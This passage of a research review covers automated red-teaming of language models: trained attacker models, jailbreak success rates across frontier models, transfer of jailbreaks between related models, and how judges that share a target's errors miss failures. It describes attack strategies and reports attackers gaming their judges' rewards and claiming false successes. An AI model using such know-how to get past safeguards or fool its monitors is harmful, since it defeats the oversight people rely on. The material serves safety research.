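In early experiments, OpenAI trained attackers against a single target, and the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Attackers trained against a fixed target did well against it but worse against others. An attacker with only one opponent can earn high rewards by repeating whatever works, so training gives it little incentive to find other attacks.

Training against many targets changed this, especially when the targets resisted different kinds of attack. OpenAI trained one early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks that had succeeded on each model against the other eight, where they often failed. GPT-Red had learned to look for each model's particular weakness instead of relying on one attack that worked on all of them.

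Both this result and Transluce's support training against several targets, but Transluce's attackers produced prompts that worked more broadly, while GPT-Red produced specialised attacks. GPT-Red could test drafts on its target during each attack, so it could find out which model's weaknesses it was dealing with.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a rerun of the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's average success rate per attempt fell with each new model and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. On direct prompt injections, where the hostile instruction is in the conversation itself, GPT-5.6 failed 0.05% of the time.

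These figures measure how well GPT-5.6 resists the attacker that helped train it, and they may overstate its resistance to others. OpenAI kept some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and whole types of task, out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these held-out groups, and 89% in the group where it did best. It failed on at least 11% of the attacks in every group, so it still has weaknesses, even if GPT-Red rarely finds one in a fresh attempt.

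### How much depends on the target's defences

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, ran a search without a trained attacker. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and combined them. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. None of the attacks changed in response to the target's answers.

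The team counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subject areas. The cost column estimates what an attacker using random search would spend to find one:

| Target | Successful random combinations, out of 1,000 | Successful expert combinations, out of 500 | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
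| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

All four were their developers' leading models, so a difference in general capability is unlikely to explain a gap this large. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), attributes the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, which can include filters on the user's request, the model's reasoning and its answer. Grok 4.5 was also more vulnerable to the random combinations than its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

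The red-teamer's choices worked about 12 times as often as random ones against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they mostly exposed the same weak areas as the random search. Experience helped a great deal against models whose defences already had gaps, but it made no visible difference against the two strongest models, where neither the red-teamer nor the random search found anything.

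The zeros don't rule out undiscovered jailbreaks. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues put the number of valid combinations at more than 100 million, so 0.3% would be at least 300,000 working jailbreaks.

The judge probably also made the count too low. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers but missed 23.6% of real successes. A combination that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, below the 75% threshold.

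Attacks that adapt can succeed where fixed ones rarely do. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) reports results from a later version of the study of 7,826 harmful requests mentioned earlier. An untrained 32-billion-parameter attacker that revised its prompts after seeing the target's answers succeeded on 5.0% of the requests against Claude Fable 5. Fixed techniques succeeded in only 0.04% of almost 47,000 attempts on the same model. These results are compatible with FAR.AI's, because a 5% success rate across many requests is far below FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak.

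Franco's results also suggest that a developer can expect only limited gains from extra search, since most successes came within the first one or two revisions. In the Google DeepMind tests, by contrast, Gemini 4 Argon gained a great deal from extra tries against a copy of itself. Argon is a much more capable attacker than the one Franco used and may have been better at learning from a long series of failures.

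### Objections from the capability side

Someone who thinks capability decides how many failures an attacker finds can accept that training works but doubt that it replaces capability. One reason is that a trained attacker may do poorly against targets newer than the ones it practised on. When OpenAI replayed GPT-Red's saved attacks on other GPT-5 models, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier models as on the later ones.

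Bullwinkel and colleagues had better results with their 14-billion-parameter attacker. After training against GPT-4.1, it succeeded on 82% to 88.5% of HarmBench requests against three models it had not seen. But those models each had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about whether an attacker trained on today's models will break next year's.

Retraining the attacker on each new target would partly solve this problem, but it requires enough access to the target and enough early successes to learn from. More training isn't always better. In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), an attacker trained on 200 goals succeeded on 77.5% of requests against GPT-4o, while one trained on 1,200 succeeded on 59.5%. Training can also make an attacker repetitive. In three runs reported in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in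 Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the spread of attacks fell to 61–63% of its original level while success continued to rise.

A second objection is that reinforcement learning rewards whatever the judge scores highly, so an attacker may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of the target's. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that when a single automatic detector supplied the reward, the attacker's prompts became simpler and often satisfied the detector without achieving the intended goal. Training on many goals with a model as judge worked better, and the resulting 8-billion-parameter attacker also improved on goals it had not been trained on.

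Judges disagree often enough for this to matter. When Burzyński and colleagues had other models re-score a sample of answers, pairs of judges agreed on 77.7% to 89.6% of verdicts. In Franco's study, a panel of five models confirmed 93.8% of the successes the attack program had flagged in one campaign but only 15.5% in another. An attacker trained on the second campaign's scores would have received most of its rewards for answers the panel didn't consider harmful.

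Much of the capability may therefore come from the judge, since these small attackers wrote their own prompts but learned from the judgments of more capable models. Burzyński and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter attacker with a 120-billion-parameter judge, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge attacks on GPT-4.1. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, the target was generally a better judge than an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model.

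This dependence is weaker when a program can check the result, as in the Google DeepMind tests. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) proposes using such checks as the reward in training. A weak attacker could then train against a much stronger agent without a strong judge. This wouldn't work for harmful advice or subtle errors in an expert answer, where someone has to understand what the target wrote.

A third objection is that GPT-Red began as a frontier model. OpenAI's tests show that training improves a very capable attacker, but a small model might gain less from the same training. It might be unable to devise the more complex attacks that appeared late in training, or to work through a long series of tests on the target.

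### The missing comparison

To choose between the two views, researchers would have to give small and large probers equal training and equal numbers of queries, and then test them on the same targets. The Microsoft study comes closest. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers from the same model family, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, against GPT-4.1. These are their success rates on HarmBench:

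| Attacker and format | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, single message | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| 14 billion, single message | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 7 billion, up to five turns | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| 14 billion, up to five turns | 60.0% | 91.0% |

The trained 7-billion-parameter model did better than the untrained 14-billion-parameter model in both formats, so training made more difference than doubling the size. The larger model was still ahead when both were trained. With training, its lead shrank from 23 points to 6.5 in conversations but grew from 4 points to 10 with single messages, so the results don't show that training generally removes a larger model's advantage.

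Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested attackers that another team had trained by a rival method. The 3-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 80.5% of HarmBench requests and the 14-billion-parameter one on 84.5%. On a second set of requests the two were almost equal, at 92.3% and 92.5%. The second result seems to fit better with the view that training matters most, but rates above 90% leave little room for a larger attacker to do better, and a harder target might separate them.

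All of these attackers are also small by current standards. The comparison would need to include a frontier model as an attacker, and a target that neither attacker can easily break. It would also need a definition of equal effort, because a small attacker can make many more attempts for the same money. A large attacker might find more failures than a small one if each gets 150 queries, but fewer if each gets the same budget.

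## The view that difference decides

Even a more capable or better-trained prober can miss errors it shares with the target if it relies on its own knowledge to decide whether an answer is wrong. In the lighthouse example, the small model had a paragraph that gave the date. Without it, the model might have put 1902 in the answer key, and the program would have marked the target's wrong answer as correct. Rephrasing the question in extra attempts would not have helped, because the key would still have been wrong.

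The case for difference starts from the fact that a judge cannot detect a mistake it would make itself, however capable it is otherwise. Suppose a target answers 100 true-or-false questions and gets 10 wrong, and a judge flags every answer that differs from its own. If the judge gets only five questions wrong, but all five are among the target's ten, it catches the other five. A second judge gets 20 questions wrong, four times as many, but they are spread evenly over the 100. It shares only two of the target's mistakes, so it catches the other eight.

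The less accurate judge also raises 18 false alarms, because it is wrong on 18 questions that the target got right. A developer would have to pick out eight real failures from its 26 flags, while every flag from the more accurate judge would mark a real failure. A judge's difference from the target is therefore most useful when someone can easily check a flagged answer, for example by looking it up.

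### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. A measure of shared mistakes has to subtract the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance. Error consistency, which researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people, does this. It counts two models as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their mistakes are independent, the share of questions on which they agree will be

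chance = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

(observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

For two models that are each 90% accurate, chance agreement is 0.81 (both right) + 0.01 (both wrong) = 0.82. If they agree on 90% of the questions, their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Both are then wrong on 5% of the questions, five times the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

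In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out two weaknesses of this measure. Two models that are always wrong would get a perfect score even if they never gave the same wrong answer. The measure also ignores confidence, so it treats a model that is 51% sure of an option the same as one that is 99% sure.

Their alternative, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA, keeps the formula but calculates agreement from the probabilities that the models assign to each option. For a single question, observed agreement is

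the sum, over all options, of p₁(option) × p₂(option).

This is how often the models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. CAPA averages it over all questions. For questions with n options, chance agreement is

p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (n − 1),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The division by n − 1 reflects an assumption that independent models would spread their wrong choices evenly over the wrong options.

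If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always put all their probability on one option, their chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 3, or 0.653. If they choose the same option on 76% of the questions, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. A value of 0 would mean they agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy, and a negative value would mean they agree less often.

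Because CAPA uses probabilities, a low value can mean that the models are unsure rather than different. For example, two identical models that gave the right option a probability of 80% on every question, and split the rest evenly among the other options, would have a CAPA of 0. Goel and colleagues found similar results with other measures, so this effect probably doesn't explain their main findings. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) adds that pairs with equal CAPA can have very different underlying correlations if they approve items at different rates. It recommends agreement measures only for preliminary screening.

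### How often models choose the same wrong answer

The largest count of shared mistakes comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by the company Hugging Face. For every pair of models, they looked only at the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option:

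| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option if choices were random | Same wrong option observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

They then tested which features of a pair of models predicted this agreement. Among the Hugging Face models, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher when the two models shared a developer and 7.6 points higher when they shared a base architecture. It was about 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy than when both were one below. On HELM, the same difference in accuracy raised agreement by about 22 points, while a shared developer raised it by only 2.

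A developer who wants a judge that makes different errors can't rely on choosing one from another company. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating quantities and found that pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more alike in their errors than other pairs.

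Multiple-choice tests may make shared failure look rarer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, put the same 79 graduate-level science questions to a large pool of models with and without answer options. At least one model got each question right when given options, but without them there were ten questions that no model got right. One likely reason is that some model in a large pool will usually guess the right option. The models didn't necessarily give the same wrong answers to those ten questions, but none could have supplied a correct answer key for them.

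Newer models also fail on the same cases in practical work. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave 32 difficult patient cases to seven leading multimodal systems, which can read images as well as text, and all seven failed on 11 of them. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture. Pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of pass-or-fail results, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures were independent. This corresponds to an error consistency of about 0.23. The benchmark consists of unusual cases, so its failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary ones.

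### Similarity bias in judges

A judge that reads a full answer might notice a mistake in it, even if the judge would have made the same mistake when answering the question itself. Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity still affects the verdict when judges read full answers. They used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, nine judges and 39 models under test. Each model answered every question twice, once with answer options and once in free text. They calculated similarity from the multiple-choice answers, and the judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference solution.

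All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher scores. But after controlling for accuracy, the partial correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B as judge ranked a weaker model above a stronger one. It scored the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%, but on the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

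Capability seems to reduce this bias without removing it. The partial correlation fell from 0.60 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge to 0.42 for the 72-billion one, and from 0.65 for the small Llama 3.1 judge to 0.45 for the large one. It was 0.65 for both Gemma judges, which have 9 and 27 billion parameters. Goel and colleagues note that proving causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without harming its capability, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

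Kim and colleagues tested cruder judges, which use their own multiple-choice answers as the answer key. These judges accept a wrong answer whenever they made the same mistake, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer. They underrated more accurate models, because they mark a correct answer wrong whenever their own answer is incorrect. Underrating is the greater problem in weak-to-strong testing. If a judge is right 80% of the time, a flawless target would score 80%, and every apparent failure would be the judge's mistake.

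Adding judges from other companies gives less protection than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A majority vote of 100 people supplied each correct answer. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, 0.391, into an effective number of independent judges:

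9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79. Sentence classification is partly interpretive, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be readings that many people would accept.

### Predicting shared mistakes from ordinary outputs

Error consistency and CAPA require questions with known answers, which a developer lacks exactly where a target knows more than anyone testing it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to compare models without them. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended chat prompts and measured how well the responses of each pair compress together. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x and xy is the two responses joined, the distance between them is

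(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

If two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, the distance is (700 − 400) / 500, or 0.6. If they share more patterns and compress to 550 together, it is 0.3. Length and choice of characters also affect the result, so Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each response, measured the distance again, and removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled distance predicted. The remainder reflects how the two models order and structure their text.

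The researchers then checked which pairs of models chose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs whose text differed more in structure did this less often on all ten, after the analysis controlled for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning. The average partial correlation between structural difference and shared wrong answers was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). With structural difference held fixed, difference in meaning didn't predict fewer shared mistakes, so two models can give answers that sound quite different and still fail on the same questions.

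The association is modest, and it weakened to −0.128 and −0.106 when the researchers measured meaning with stronger models. It also weakened with some common compression programs, but it was still of some use in choosing models. When groups of five models voted on answers, the majority was wrong on 11.4% of questions in groups chosen for structural difference, compared with 12.7% in equally capable groups, or about a tenth fewer errors. Tieman and Markou think the gain was small partly because the 38 models, from 20 providers, offered little diversity to choose from.

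### The trend towards similar mistakes

If models become more alike as they improve, there will be even less diversity to choose from. Goel and colleagues examined this with 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in its group. The average rose with accuracy on both benchmarks and within individual subjects. It rose more steeply among models trained to follow instructions. The few models with an unusual architecture provided little evidence that changing the architecture would prevent the rise.

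One possible explanation is that progress removes the mistakes particular to one model faster than those it shares with others. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert advice, assumes this. Suppose a model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong, including five that most models also get wrong and 15 that are particular to it. Its successor gets six wrong, of which four are shared and two are its own. The successor's mistakes are more similar to other models' because the shared proportion has risen from a quarter to two-thirds, even though the number of shared mistakes has fallen.

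These invented numbers also show why judges that differ from most models would become more valuable and scarcer. Almost any other model could have exposed the 15 mistakes peculiar to the older model, but it would expose only two of the successor's mistakes. Exposing the other four would take a judge that differs from most models. If capable models keep converging, the judges that differ most will tend to be less capable, and they will raise more false alarms. The developer of a leading model could have to choose between a judge that misses the model's mistakes and one whose flags are mostly wrong.

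### Shared blind spots or hard questions

The main challenge to this trend is *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that error consistency, CAPA and the count of identical wrong options all ignore how much questions differ in difficulty. The paper reanalyses data from the study of the two leaderboards, which Nikhil Garg also worked on.

Suppose two models always answer 80 easy questions correctly and toss a coin on each of 20 hard ones. Each scores 90% on average. They agree on all the easy questions and on about half of the hard ones, so their observed agreement is about 90% and their error consistency is about 0.44, the same as in the earlier example. But once we know which questions are hard, one model's mistakes don't help predict the other's.

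Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from exam design, to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. They then measured how much correlation between models remained after accounting for both. On HELM, most of it disappeared, and some pairs of models became slightly negatively correlated. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the correlation shrank, but some structure remained. The models there formed two clusters, which matched who had built them more closely than how accurate they were or which subjects they did well in.

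The correction can also remove real correlation. The method estimates difficulty from the same models' answers, so a question that every model gets wrong because of a shared blind spot will just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their training, the method found almost no correlation between them. As they added models from other developers, correlation among the OpenAI models appeared. They conclude that they cannot tell from the HELM data whether its models are independent or all so similar that the method misses their correlation.

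The cause of the shared mistakes matters a great deal when a developer chooses the next judge, though not when estimating how many failures a judge misses. If difficulty explains the mistakes, an equally capable judge from another family will fail on the same questions, and only a more capable one will help. If shared training explains them, a differently trained judge could help without being more capable. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions, which counts against difficulty as the whole explanation of their trend, but they didn't fit a model of difficulty as Jo and colleagues did.

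Forecasting studies raise the same problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared six models and found that the correlation rose from 0.42 for events before their training ended to 0.62 for later ones. Models' errors may therefore be most alike on questions whose answers none of them could have learned. But a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once, so some of this correlation would appear even among unrelated forecasters. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, which suggests that surprise doesn't fully explain the models' correlation, though that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

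*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reports a pattern that runs against the trend. It tested 12 models on common-sense problems in which a prominent detail points to the wrong answer. Failures overlapped most among the weaker open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.7, the best performer, was the least like the others. However, the study measured overlap by dividing the number of problems that both models failed by the number that at least one failed, which produces higher overlap for models that fail more often. Two models that each fail 80% of the problems independently would have an overlap of 0.67, compared with 0.05 for two that each fail 10%. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also found an average correlation of 0.90 among the models that did worst on its 62 tasks, so similar failures aren't confined to the most capable models.

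The 2026 studies leave little doubt that current models share many mistakes. But these studies don't settle whether models' mistakes overlap more as capability increases, after controlling for question difficulty. The best evidence that they do still comes from the 2025 leaderboard studies.

### How much difference is worth

Even where models do differ, the benefit depends on how accurate they are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

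p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. The first term is the overlap that independent models would have, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds.

Researchers tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five sets of claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between paired models from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn far more by testing particular pairs than by checking which families the models belong to.

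The formula shows how difference trades off against accuracy. In the following calculations, the target accepts 20% of false claims:

| Share of false claims the judge accepts | Correlation with the target's mistakes | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% |
| 30% | 0 | 6.0% |

A judge that accepts 30% of false claims, but whose mistakes are independent of the target's, misses slightly fewer of the target's mistakes than a judge that accepts only 10% but whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.36 with the target's. Difference can therefore make up for lower accuracy in principle. In practice, a change of family achieved a correlation of 0.26, and at that level the 30% judge does worse than a judge from the target's own family that is as accurate as the target. A judge from a different family is worth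 choosing if it is nearly as accurate, but current differences between families are too small to make up for a much weaker judge.

Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same fixed claims. When a judge instead reads the target's own answer, its wording and reasoning could persuade the judge, and the two models' mistakes might correlate more.

### From judging answers to searching for failures

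Nearly all this evidence concerns models that answer or judge questions someone else has chosen, whereas a prober chooses its own. CAPA averages agreement over a whole benchmark, but a prober may need only one unusual question to expose a gap, and two models that agree on almost everything could still differ on that question. None of these studies took equally capable probers that differed in their similarity to the target and counted the failures each one found.

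Shared mistakes hide a failure only when the verdict depends on what the prober or judge knows. In the Wikipedia study by Song and colleagues, the source paragraph supplied the answer, and in Google DeepMind's injection tests, a program checked which tool the agent had called. In both cases, a prober that shared all of the target's false beliefs could still have reported failures correctly. The argument applies most strongly to open-ended probing of knowledge without a reference text, where a model writes both the question and the answer key.

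A quiz judge that favours answers like its own misses failures when the target is similar to it. In jailbreak testing, the same bias can inflate the number of failures, because a high score means the attack succeeded. The judge used by Burzyński and colleagues may have scored its own answers too highly, which would make the target look weaker than it is.

A prober that differs from its target might also ask questions that the target's developers never considered. The closest evidence comes from training, where Goel and colleagues found that a strong model gained more from a weaker model's labels when the two made different mistakes. But labelling examples is a different task from finding weaknesses, and resemblance could be more useful for attacks. A jailbreak developed on one model sometimes works on another, and a prober that resembles its target might be better at predicting which prompts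 will succeed.

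## Does it help a prober to resemble its target?

In jailbreak research, resembling the target seems to help. A prompt that breaks one model often breaks another. Researchers call this transfer, and it happens most reliably when the two models are alike. A tester could therefore develop attacks on a model that resembles the target and then try them on the target. If shared mistakes hide failures, though, a prober should do better the less it resembles its target.

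### Transfer between similar models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured this with 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 known jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 adversarial prompts, and had every model answer each prompt ten times. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1. They defined a prompt's strength against a model as the average score of that model's ten answers, and counted the prompt as successful if at least one answer scored 0.5 or more.

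The researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts to measure how similar two models are. A model turns each prompt it reads into a long list of numbers, and prompts that it treats alike get similar lists. For each prompt, the researchers found the 100 other prompts with the most similar lists in each model. The similarity score is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs that both models have, divided by the number that at least one of them has. If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, they share 50 of 150 pairs per prompt, and the score is 0.33.

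The team then calculated how well an attack's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another, for all 380 pairs of models, counting each direction separately. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so resemblance wasn't necessary for strong transfer.

The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which leaves 15 distinct pairs. Three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models from successive releases, so similar safety training at Meta could explain part of the pattern.

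A second experiment gives better evidence of a causal link. Angell and colleagues made three pairs of models from different families more alike through further training. The largest rise in similarity, from 0.28 to 0.42, is equivalent to going from 44 shared neighbours in 100 to 59. In all three pairs, attacks that were strong on one model then worked better on the other. But the training could also have changed which attacks were strong on the first model. Training the same model for equally long to imitate an unrelated one would show how much of the gain came from resembling the target.

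### How alike two models have to be

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a controlled test. The researchers started with 75 one-billion-parameter models that others had pretrained, using three separate runs on each of 25 datasets. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, changing only the order of the training examples. The resulting 150 models were the same size and had been pretrained on the same amount of text, so their capabilities probably differed much less than those of models from different developers.

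The team tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on every model, 20 times each, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. In the following comparison, a prompt reliably breaks a model if it works at least 90% of the time:

| What the two models share | Correlation between their failure rates across prompts | Prompts that reliably break one model and also the other | Failure rate on the other model's weakest tenth of prompts, relative to that model |
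|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

Sharing a pretraining run mattered far more than sharing data. Repeating one run with the same starting values and data order produced models whose correlation with the original and with each other was only 0.844. Tiny differences in how the hardware carried out the calculations apparently gave the models different weaknesses. Two models from one developer can therefore differ in their weaknesses almost as much as two models trained on different data.

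Resemblance matters more to a tester who carries over a single attack than to one who carries over hundreds. The 321 or so prompts that work best on one model would succeed only about 8% less often on an unrelated model. But among 91 attack templates (wordings that fit around many different requests), the best one for a model was also the best for its partner in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, compared with 27% of pairs that shared only their data.

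The correlations also make unrelated models look more alike than they are, because some templates work on almost every model and some requests are hard for any model to refuse. When Chang and colleagues removed both effects from a subset of the prompts, the difference in correlation between pairs that shared a run and pairs that shared only data grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Question difficulty causes the same problem when researchers count shared mistakes.

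All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the automatic judge missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 53%, which the researchers lowered to 28% after checking a sample by hand. But the same pattern appeared in human labels for four of the models, and in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, found inherited weaknesses in larger families of models. Attacks developed on a publicly released model worked better on models fine-tuned from it than on models with a different origin. A developer can therefore expect many attacks on an early version of a model to work on later versions from the same pretraining run, unless it has trained those versions to resist them. It should search for attacks again after a new pretraining run, even if the data hasn't changed.

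### Models attacking copies of themselves

A model's closest match is a copy of itself. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Scale AI had commercial models attack copies of themselves on 50 HarmBench requests. Each attacker planned its own attacks, had up to ten rounds per request, and could learn from its earlier failures. Over 12 months of model releases, success rates rose by 28% for Claude models and by 66% for both Gemini and OpenAI models.

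This doesn't show that resemblance helped. As Kritz and colleagues point out, a low rate can mean either a robust target or a weak attacker, and the rise could reflect more capable attackers. A larger test used 200 requests and also gave the attackers strategies written by human red-teamers. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful attacker against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 60.5%, although the attackers included Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

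The prompt-injection tests by Kurakin and colleagues allow a fairer comparison, because the three Gemini Flash models are close in capability and each attacked all three. On average, the models succeeded in 42.7% of scenarios against copies of themselves and 45.7% against the other two. Each model appears equally often as attacker and as target in both averages, so differences in skill and robustness largely cancel out. With 100 scenarios per pair, a three-point gap could easily be chance, but a large advantage from attacking a copy of the same model would have been visible.

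### Attackers from the same family and from others

The same tests included attackers from other developers. Against Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 0.9% of scenarios in this comparison, slightly less often than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Against Gemini 3.6 Flash, Kimi K3 succeeded in 91% and GLM-5.3 in about 89%, while the paper reports Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate as 83% in one table and 89% in another. Being from the same family as the target therefore gave Gemini 3.8 Flash no clear advantage against either model.

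The design may hide any benefit of resembling the target. All the attackers started with strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model, so even those unrelated to the target already had some of the knowledge that a related model might have brought.

*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports a direct comparison with fewer models. The target was a Gemma-3-12B agent that used tools for banking, travel and office tasks. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen attacker achieved its injection goals 29.3% of the time, compared with 23.8% for an attacker based on Gemma-3-12B itself. The researchers conclude that the attacker's capability matters more than its family. The Qwen model is smaller but from a newer generation, so it may well be the more capable of the two. The gap is also modest, given that the smallest of the four task groups has only 14 cases but makes up a quarter of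 the average.

Results that seem to favour related models can have other explanations too. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), an attacker trained against a small Qwen model did better on a much larger Qwen model than on targets from two other families. But attackers trained against those other targets broke the small Qwen model about as often as the attacker trained against it, so Qwen models may be easier to break.

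### Carrying a failure and noticing one

The evidence makes more sense if resemblance and difference help with separate tasks. Suppose a target gets 50 questions wrong. A closely related model gives the same wrong answer to 40 of them, while an unrelated model gives the same wrong answer to 15 and gets the other 35 right.

A tester who has an answer key but can question the target only a few times could first look for questions that another model gets wrong. The related model would yield 40 questions that the target also gets wrong, compared with 15 from the unrelated model. If the tester has no answer key and uses the other model as the judge, the unrelated model would be more useful, because it would detect 35 of the target's mistakes while the related model would detect only 10.

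Resemblance therefore helps when a tester finds a failure on one model and tries it on another. It is a drawback when the prober or judge has to notice a mistake that it might also make, and judges tend to favour models like themselves.

In many automated searches, the attacker doesn't have to carry failures over from another model or judge the answers. In the Google DeepMind tests, for example, it tried its prompts directly on the target, and a program checked the answers. Under these conditions, the attacker's similarity to the target made no visible difference, but its capability made a large one.

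A developer can also use a close relative of the target to develop attacks and an unrelated model to judge the answers. Kritz and colleagues found another reason to separate these roles. In early trials, their attackers judged their own attacks and reported many false successes, so the team had GPT-4o judge instead and o3 check its verdicts.

### Transfer without resemblance

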